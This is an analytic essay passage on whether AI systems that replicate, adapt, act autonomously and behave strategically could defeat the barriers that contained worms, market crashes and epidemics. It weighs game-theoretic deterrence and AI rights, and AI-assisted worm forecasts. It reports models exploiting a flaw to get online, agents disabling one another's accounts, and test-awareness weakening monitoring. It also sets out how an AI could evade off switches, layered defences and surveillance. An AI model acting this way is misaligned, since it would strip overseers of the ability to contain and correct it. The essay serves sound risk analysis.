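Combinations also complicate the forecast in premise 3. Suppose that each property has an 80 percent chance of appearing in some future AI system. If the properties are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. If they always occur together, it is 80 percent. If the system never lacks more than one of them, the four 20 percent chances of lacking one add up to 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of all four. So the same estimates for the individual properties are compatible with any chance from 20 to 80 percent for the combination.

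One reason to expect a figure above 41 percent is that better general reasoning probably helps a model work alone, get around obstacles and anticipate opponents, so autonomy, adaptation and strategic behavior should tend to appear together. Replication fits this pattern less clearly, because small models are easier to copy but large ones are better at strategy.

Evidence can even make each of two properties more likely while making it less likely that they occur together. In an example from Salmon, two atoms each emit a particle, which has a 20 percent chance of being an electron and a 10 percent chance of being a positron, the electron's antiparticle. The two particles then meet and destroy each other, which happens only if one was an electron and the other a positron. For each atom, the chance that it emitted an electron rises to 50 percent, but the chance that both did falls from 4 percent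 to zero. Similarly, if researchers found that small models copy themselves easily and that only very large ones deceive people well, they should become more confident that AI will have each ability, but possibly less confident that one system will soon have both. Evidence can also count against each of two hypotheses and still support their being true together, as Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers prove in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*.

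### Complexity and tight coupling

A new combination is a good reason for caution, even before anyone has identified the mechanism, if dangerous interactions are common, but a weak one if they are rare. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that one particular combination of features makes a system very dangerous. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes these features as *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand, and *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part rapidly affects others.

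Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Operators have time to work out what is happening if the system is loosely coupled, and they know what to do, even if they have to act fast, if it is simple. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. The Flash Crash fits this description fairly well, since the trading programs reacted to one another within fractions of a second and the crash could happen without any of them malfunctioning.

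Perrow also thought that safety measures often make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to Princeton University Press's page for his book *Normal Accidents*, a test of a new safety system also helped cause the Chernobyl disaster.

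Dulac and colleagues accept that the two features raise risk but call Perrow's conclusion "overly pessimistic". They think he mistakenly considered only one way of making a system safer, adding backup devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material or loosen the links between parts, and these measures often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. Like barrier C, lifeboats work in much the same way whatever combination of failures came before.

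Other researchers tried to refute Perrow by pointing to organizations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues reply that these are not examples of the dangerous combination. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and left enough space between planes for controllers to correct mistakes. This supports Perrow's view of coupling and shows that people can sometimes separate the parts of a dangerous combination.

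Hopkins is more critical. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which systems it applies to, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. The vagueness makes it hard to estimate how often complex, tightly coupled systems fail, because we can't count the ones that ran for decades without a disaster unless we can identify such systems in advance. Perrow said that accidents of this type are rare, and that by "normal" he meant they were built into the system, not that they happened often. His theory makes it plausible that two features can be much worse together than apart, but it doesn't show how often that is true of two features chosen for some other reason.

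### Bacteria under several drugs

Researchers can count these cases properly with antibiotics, because they can test every combination. Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, grew a disease-causing strain of *E. coli* with up to five of eight antibiotics at a time. They tested each drug at three low doses, which gave 251 two-drug combinations, 1,512 three-drug, 5,670 four-drug and 13,608 five-drug ones.

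They measured how fast the bacteria grew relative to bacteria given no drug, and they expected the effects of drugs that don't interact to multiply. If three such drugs each leave growth at 90 percent, any two should leave it at 81 percent and all three at about 73 percent. The researchers distinguished two kinds of departure from expected growth: a *net* interaction, where the expectation is predicted from the effects of the single drugs, and an *emergent* interaction, where it is predicted from the effects of all the smaller combinations.

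Suppose the first two drugs strengthen each other and leave growth at 30 percent, while the third has no effect on how they work. All three should then leave growth at 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. If they do, the net interaction is large, since 27 is far below 73, but there is no emergent interaction, because anyone who had tested the pairs could have predicted the result. If growth is 70 percent instead, the third drug has disrupted the other two in a way that no test of the pairs would have revealed.

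Tekin and colleagues found that both kinds of interaction became more frequent as they added drugs. Many biologists had assumed that the effects of large combinations mostly cancel out. According to UCLA, where the team worked, 1,676 of the four-drug combinations tested (about 30 percent) and 6,443 of the five-drug combinations (about 47 percent) suppressed the bacteria better than expected. The researchers counted only large departures from the expected effect, which excluded the tiny deviations that any experiment would produce.

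Net interactions increasingly made the drugs stronger than expected, while emergent ones increasingly made them weaker. A combination that was stronger than expected from its single drugs was seldom stronger than expected from its smaller combinations, so most of the extra strength came from pairs or other subsets. Forecasters who study systems with two or three of the properties should therefore find many, but not all, of the interactions in a system with all four. This makes the polio vaccine and Guan's worm more valuable as evidence than Slammer.

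The 47 percent figure does not carry over to AI. All eight drugs attack the growth of one organism, so they have many ways to affect one another, whereas two features of an invention may be unrelated. Tekin and colleagues say that their pattern may be specific to the system they studied. Other researchers have proposed formulas that predict the effect of three drugs from the effects of pairs. Tekin's team regards that work as complementary, because an interaction still exists even if a formula predicts it. Still, if such formulas work well, even emergent interactions hinder forecasting less than they seem to. Like the drugs, the four properties all affect a single outcome, in this case whether people can contain the system, so they are more likely to interact than 20 properties picked at random.

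### New combinations in patents

Inventions are a closer comparison to AI than antibiotics are, and there is some evidence about how new combinations of technology turn out. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Inventors who tried new components and new combinations produced less useful inventions on average. But the results of new combinations varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Reusing familiar components beyond a certain point also made results more variable, though Fleming had predicted the opposite.

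One would expect this greater spread if novelty mostly undercuts the inference from a combination's parts. The record of older inventions becomes a less precise guide to a new combination, so the outcome can be better or worse than forecast. But citations measure usefulness to other inventors, and a "failure" here is a patent that hardly anyone cited. Fleming's results therefore can't be used to estimate how often new combinations do harm.

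A wider spread of outcomes can matter a great deal even if the average stays the same. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and a disaster is anything more than three standard deviations below the average, which happens about 0.13 percent of the time. If the standard deviation grows by half, the threshold for disaster is two standard deviations below the average, and the chance of crossing it rises to about 2.3 percent, 17 times what it was. The forecaster would still be right to expect an ordinary outcome, but she would need to spend far more on preparing for a bad one.

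## Whether this combination removes what contained earlier systems

According to Premise 4, the barriers held because each precedent lacked the other properties. One way to test this is to ask, for each barrier, which property would overcome it and whether an AI system has done so. A step past a barrier is *demonstrated* if an AI system has overcome a barrier of that kind, even if only in a test. It is *plausible* if existing abilities would probably be enough but nobody has clearly seen it happen, and *speculative* if it would take abilities that no AI system has shown.

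### The barriers one by one

Knight Capital could have ended its losses at any time by disconnecting eight servers. Switching off a replicator is harder because defenders have to find and remove every copy. Suppose they have a 99 percent chance of removing any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of removing all the copies is about 92 percent (0.99<sup>8</sup>) if there are eight, but about 1 in 23,000 if there are a thousand, and one remaining copy can start the spread again. Guan's worm could lose any one machine and keep working, so the ability to survive the loss of a machine has been demonstrated for small models on test networks. It is speculative for the largest models, which need a data center.

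Patches stop a worm that has only a few ways in. Guan's worm found others, so this step has been demonstrated too. An attacker may also find flaws that nobody has patched. Halstead and Righetti report that in Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into a working attack 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic, Mythos can also exploit a newly published flaw within hours, which used to take days or weeks. Users may therefore have only hours to install a new patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

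Combining several defenses makes a stronger barrier, at least against blind selection. HIV rarely escapes three effective drugs because resistance to only one gives the virus no advantage. Foresight removes much of this protection, because a planner can work toward things that are useless until combined. A burglar who needs a key, an alarm code and a ladder can collect them one at a time. Similarly, Mythos 5 looked for money to get a phone number so that it could open an e-mail account and register with PyPI. Extra layers still help against a planner, because each is another chance to fail. But a planner with an even chance of getting past each of three layers gets past all of them one time in eight, which is far better than a virus can do. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody has tested it against serious layered defenses.

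Limits that people set in advance are weaker against an agent that can extend them. OpenAI's models did this when they exploited a software flaw to get online, but that is evidence only of modest extensions. Mythos 5 never got the money it needed for the phone number.

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash would be harder to defeat, because no trading program controlled it. An agent that knew what triggered the pause could plausibly stay just below that level or trade somewhere without a pause. The idea that an agent could get around Perimeter's requirement for physical evidence is speculative, because faking nuclear explosions is much harder than faking a report of an attack.

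Strategic behavior also threatens surveillance. Laboratories can track influenza because strains do not deliberately evade detection. Volkswagen's engineers, however, designed cars that fully controlled their emissions only in tests. Newer Claude models more often generated statements that they were being tested, so such models could plausibly make monitoring less reliable.

Finally, an AI system has no employees who might refuse orders or leak its secrets. Models do sometimes refuse, as one Qwen model did in most of its copying runs. But a manager planning a fraud at a company with 40 employees has to worry that any of them might object, while anyone who retrains a single model not to refuse can copy it without limit. While a company runs the model, its staff can still object. The complete loss of this human check is speculative, because no AI system is known to have run for long without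 any human operator.

| Barrier | Example | Property that weakens it | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Knight's servers | Replication | Demonstrated for small models, speculative for the largest |
| Patches for known flaws | Worms | Adaptation | Demonstrated |
| Limits set in advance | Knight's router | Autonomy and adaptation | Demonstrated for modest extensions |
| Several defenses at once | HIV drugs | Strategic behavior, through foresight | Plausible |
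| Automatic pause | Flash Crash | Strategic behavior | Plausible |
| Surveillance | Influenza | Strategic behavior | Plausible |
| Members who leak or refuse | Volkswagen | Autonomy without people | Speculative |
| Physical evidence | Perimeter | Strategic behavior | Speculative |

Most of these barriers can be weakened by just one of the four properties, but combining the properties still adds something, because earlier systems that got past one barrier usually met another. Slammer had no off switch, but it could not infect a patched computer. HIV can evolve resistance to single drugs, but seldom to three effective ones taken together. A system that could replicate, adapt and plan would get past the off switch and the patch, and perhaps some layered defenses. Guan's worm has already gotten past both the off switch and the patch, although the researchers had planted the flaws it used. The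 case that such a system could get past layered defenses still rests mainly on a forecast.

Two kinds of precedent don't fit premise 4. Australia never contained its rabbits, so there was no successful barrier for the combination to remove. Companies and states moved slowly, which gave outsiders time to respond, but speed removes that barrier, and speed is not one of the four properties. This precedent supports the more modest claim that AI is new in its speed and scale.

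### What the combination leaves in place

An AI system needs chips and electricity however cleverly it behaves. This is a tighter limit than rabbits faced, because grass is far more widespread than data centers. A data center also has an owner, a fixed location and a large electricity bill. The limit is weaker for small models, and if Zhou and Freeman are right about smart ovens and TV boxes, it will weaken further.

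Detection also still works, because it can respond to what a program does and not just to which flaw it uses. Halstead and Righetti explain that older security software looked for known code, while modern software uses machine learning to spot unusual activity, such as one device scanning a whole network. A worm that kept changing its approach would still have to contact other machines, and doing so slowly to avoid notice would give defenders longer to act. Partly for this reason, Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case worm could do $10 billion to $150 billion in damage today. Their estimate for 2017, $100 billion, is toward the high end of that range.

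The law can restrain the people who train, host or rent out AI systems, whatever properties the systems have. This works best for large models, which only a few companies can run. It works less well for open-weight models, because they have many users, who may be anonymous. Cloud companies and other owners of large computers are still easy to find, though.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, but whether this is enough depends on timing. Halstead and Righetti think AI helps attackers exploit flaws faster and helps software companies write patches faster, but does less to get users to install them. They therefore expect each advance in AI to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to benefit more, as companies release new software already checked with AI.

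That dangerous period is probably shorter than it was when half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. In 2021, owners of servers running Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software patched 80 percent of them within 10 days and more than 92 percent within 23, presumably hurrying because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. But even 10 days is a long time if an AI can exploit a published flaw in hours.

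### Conflicts between the properties

The four properties can also interfere with one another. The best-documented conflict is between strategic behavior and replication. The models that deceive people well are too large to copy easily.

Copies can also come into conflict with one another. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that millions of copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker, provided they can coordinate. The Claude agents that disabled one another's accounts did not fit this description, because they were instances of the same model with conflicting tasks. Copies with identical parameters may still conflict if each one aims to finish its own task or keep itself running. However, many of those agents eventually reached a truce, so conflict between copies may only delay a problem.

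Adaptation may change a system's goals. If copies vary and some spread faster than others, selection favors whatever helps them spread, whether or not it serves the original goal. Programs in Tierra lost their copying code because shorter programs multiplied faster. A population of AI copies might similarly lose its capacity for long-term planning if planning used a lot of computing power and did little to help the copies spread. That would make the population less dangerous in one way, but it might also lose any restraint its developers had trained into it.

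An agent that foresaw such changes would have a reason to avoid them. Salib has argued in other work that AIs with goals have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly, presumably in part because a better version might have different goals. Strategic behavior would then limit adaptation, but only weakly if the agent can learn new skills without risking its goals, as Guan's worm did by reading security advisories while its parameters stayed fixed.

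### Deterrence and bargaining

An AI system that behaves strategically takes account of what people will do next. This makes it hard to monitor, but could also give people a new way to restrain it, through threats or deals. Neither works on a virus, because a virus doesn't anticipate what people will do.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, develop this idea with game theory. They consider AIs that reason strategically, have goals in conflict with human ones, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein assign these illustrative payoffs:

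| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and people are in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

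Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. The two sides could then trade, which would raise the payoff from mutual peace. Suppose it rises to 6,000 each. An AI that expects people to keep the peace now does better by keeping it too, since attacking would bring only 5,000. But an AI that expects an attack should still attack, so each side would need some reason to trust the other. Courts can also fine an AI that owns property, so threats of punishment begin to work.

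Salib and Goldstein also point out that an off switch doesn't have to be perfect to deter an attack. In their original table, suppose a switch works with probability *p* and leaves an attacking AI with nothing. Attacking peaceful people is then worth 5,000 × (1 − *p*) to the AI, which is less than the 3,000 it gets from mutual peace if the switch works more than 40 percent of the time. A world with many copies and an unreliable way of shutting them down might therefore be fairly safe, provided the AI cares about being shut down and believes people will leave it alone if it behaves.

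Some evidence suggests that AI systems can bargain. In Anthropic's test, for example, Mythos 5 reached truces with its rivals. But those agents were about equally capable, and the proposal has more problems when one side is more capable than the other.

In one example from the paper, a war between people and an AI would destroy 20 percent of the resources they are fighting over, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI instead had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 72 percent from fighting and people could expect 8. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but people would get at most 28 percent. If the AI could win without destroying anything or running any risk, it would have no reason to make a deal. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal can't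 restrain an AI that powerful.

They are more hopeful about AIs that are merely better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and could repair its own servers in an hour. A person would need ten hours for the repair and charge $50 an hour. The AI would still gain by paying the person $500 and spending its hour on research.

Replication weakens this argument. *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops the idea from Salib and Goldstein's paper. A commenter on the post objects that an AI doesn't have a fixed size as a person does. Two people on an island with just enough food for two can both gain by cooperating. But if one of them is an alien who can split into two and is also the better worker, it gains by killing the other and feeding a copy of itself. In the server example, the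 AI has no need to hire anyone if it can run another copy for less than $500. A reply in the thread is that the alien might get hurt in the fight. That is a fair point, but it relies on deterrence, not trade. Another LessWrong discussion, *Comparative advantage and AI*, notes that the theorem behind the trade argument compares trading only with being left alone. It doesn't rule out gaining even more by killing the other side and taking what they have.

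For similar reasons, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves. The AI population could soon far exceed the human one, and copies that coordinated easily might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. A system that copied itself without permission would raise the same problem, and humans would also have trouble knowing whom to bargain with. If the copies had diverged, a contract with one would not bind the rest, and fining one would not deter another.

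I find the case for deterrence stronger than the case for rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights to moderately powerful AIs can't make conflict more likely, because in their model conflict is practically certain without those rights. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If conflict is less likely than their model assumes, giving AIs property might strengthen them more than it pacifies them. An imperfect off switch, by contrast, is useful whether or not the AI would have attacked.

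### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject much of this framing in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that people can keep AI from acquiring dangerous power in the first place, however capable it becomes, and that there are many ways to do so besides training it to have good values or having a person approve every action. Some come from older branches of engineering:

- automatic circuit breakers, like the pause in the Flash Crash;
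- giving each system access only to what it needs for its task;
- designing systems so that people can reverse their actions.

They also want most defenses to be "downstream" of the AI, where an attack would do its damage. For example, an e-mail filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. This directly challenges premise 4, because such a barrier doesn't depend on the attacker lacking any property. It also suggests that defenses against criminals would give some protection against an AI that escapes and copies itself. The essay treats that scenario as misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

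Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that organizations will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has done well with less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

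This is convincing for clumsy systems but less so for strategic ones, which might behave well until they had something to gain by behaving badly. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, noting that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Testing revealed what Mythos 5 would do, but the tests harmed outsiders, and the models' awareness of being tested makes good results harder to trust.

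The essay also excludes military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and special pressures. This is a large gap for anyone interested in autonomous weapons. Although the essay draws on the history of steamboats, mines and aircraft, it says there is no useful reference class for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. On that narrow point, it agrees with the conclusion of the combination argument. Its optimism rests more on the barriers it expects people to build than on a rate in the historical record.

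Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that institutions should prepare to adapt to effects nobody foresees. *AI is not normal technology* disagrees with them less in practice than its title suggests. It rejects their premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

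### Catastrophe without agency

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and people keep AI systems under control, AI could still contribute to a catastrophe, because people can supply whichever of the four properties a system lacks. For example, the strategy behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, came from the people who designed and aimed it. A government or criminal group with a very capable AI could do much more damage, even if the AI never formed a plan of its own.

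In that case some of the old barriers return. The people involved can leak, refuse or go to prison, and each can direct only so many systems at once. AI may weaken these barriers by reducing the number of people needed. If each conspirator has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plot in a given year, a plot that needs 100 people has a 63 percent chance of being exposed within a year, while one that needs five has about a 5 percent chance.

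A catastrophe might not require anyone to intend harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "systemic" risks, which arise from how AI fits into society and don't require any single system to behave badly. Its examples include mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few hands, and people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose the ability to do things themselves. The Flash Crash was similar on a small scale, since each program did roughly what its owner wanted.

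None of this refutes premise 4, which is about how well barriers work against a particular kind of system. But disproving that premise, or showing that no AI system will ever combine the four properties, would remove one route to disaster and leave these others open.

### Adjusting a past rate

Worms that people build with AI's help are one danger that forecasters can estimate from past attacks. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, WannaCry and NotPetya, and derive a rate of about 13 percent a year. Only NotPetya came close to $10 billion, so the rate for attacks of that size is nearer 6 percent.

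They then ask what would change if AI made scarce "elite exploits" widely available. An elite exploit, as they use the term, is a way of breaking into widely used software that gives an attacker extensive control and spreads without any user clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on leaked exploits of this kind. In the scenario, anyone could download an AI model with no safeguards, and a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could use it to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

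GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely it was that at least one worm attack in 2026 would cost $10 billion or more.

| | With no further progress in AI | If AI made elite exploits widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| Median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |

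The estimated chance roughly tripled in both groups. The respondents started near the historical rate and raised it because one barrier, the difficulty of developing the exploit, was gone. Some noted that lone hackers are numerous and less restrained than governments. Other barriers remained, such as detection and many people's unwillingness to launch such an attack, which may be why the estimates did not rise to near certainty.

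The median respondents also thought the risk would be lower if the developer kept the model on its own computers with safeguards, or gave selected defenders a four-month head start before releasing it. But respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

These numbers are rough. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. Respondents also put the expected annual damage from worms, without further AI progress, at $10 billion to $15 billion. That is about ten times what the record implies, and Halstead and Righetti find it implausible. The tripling is probably more informative than the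 percentages, since someone who overestimates both chances by the same factor still gets the ratio right.

The scenario also concerns people using AI, so the forecasters could draw on decades of evidence about how often hackers and governments are willing to release a destructive worm. To make the same adjustment for an AI system that spread on its own initiative, they would need to know how often AI systems try to do so, and the only evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers gave the systems a reason to spread.
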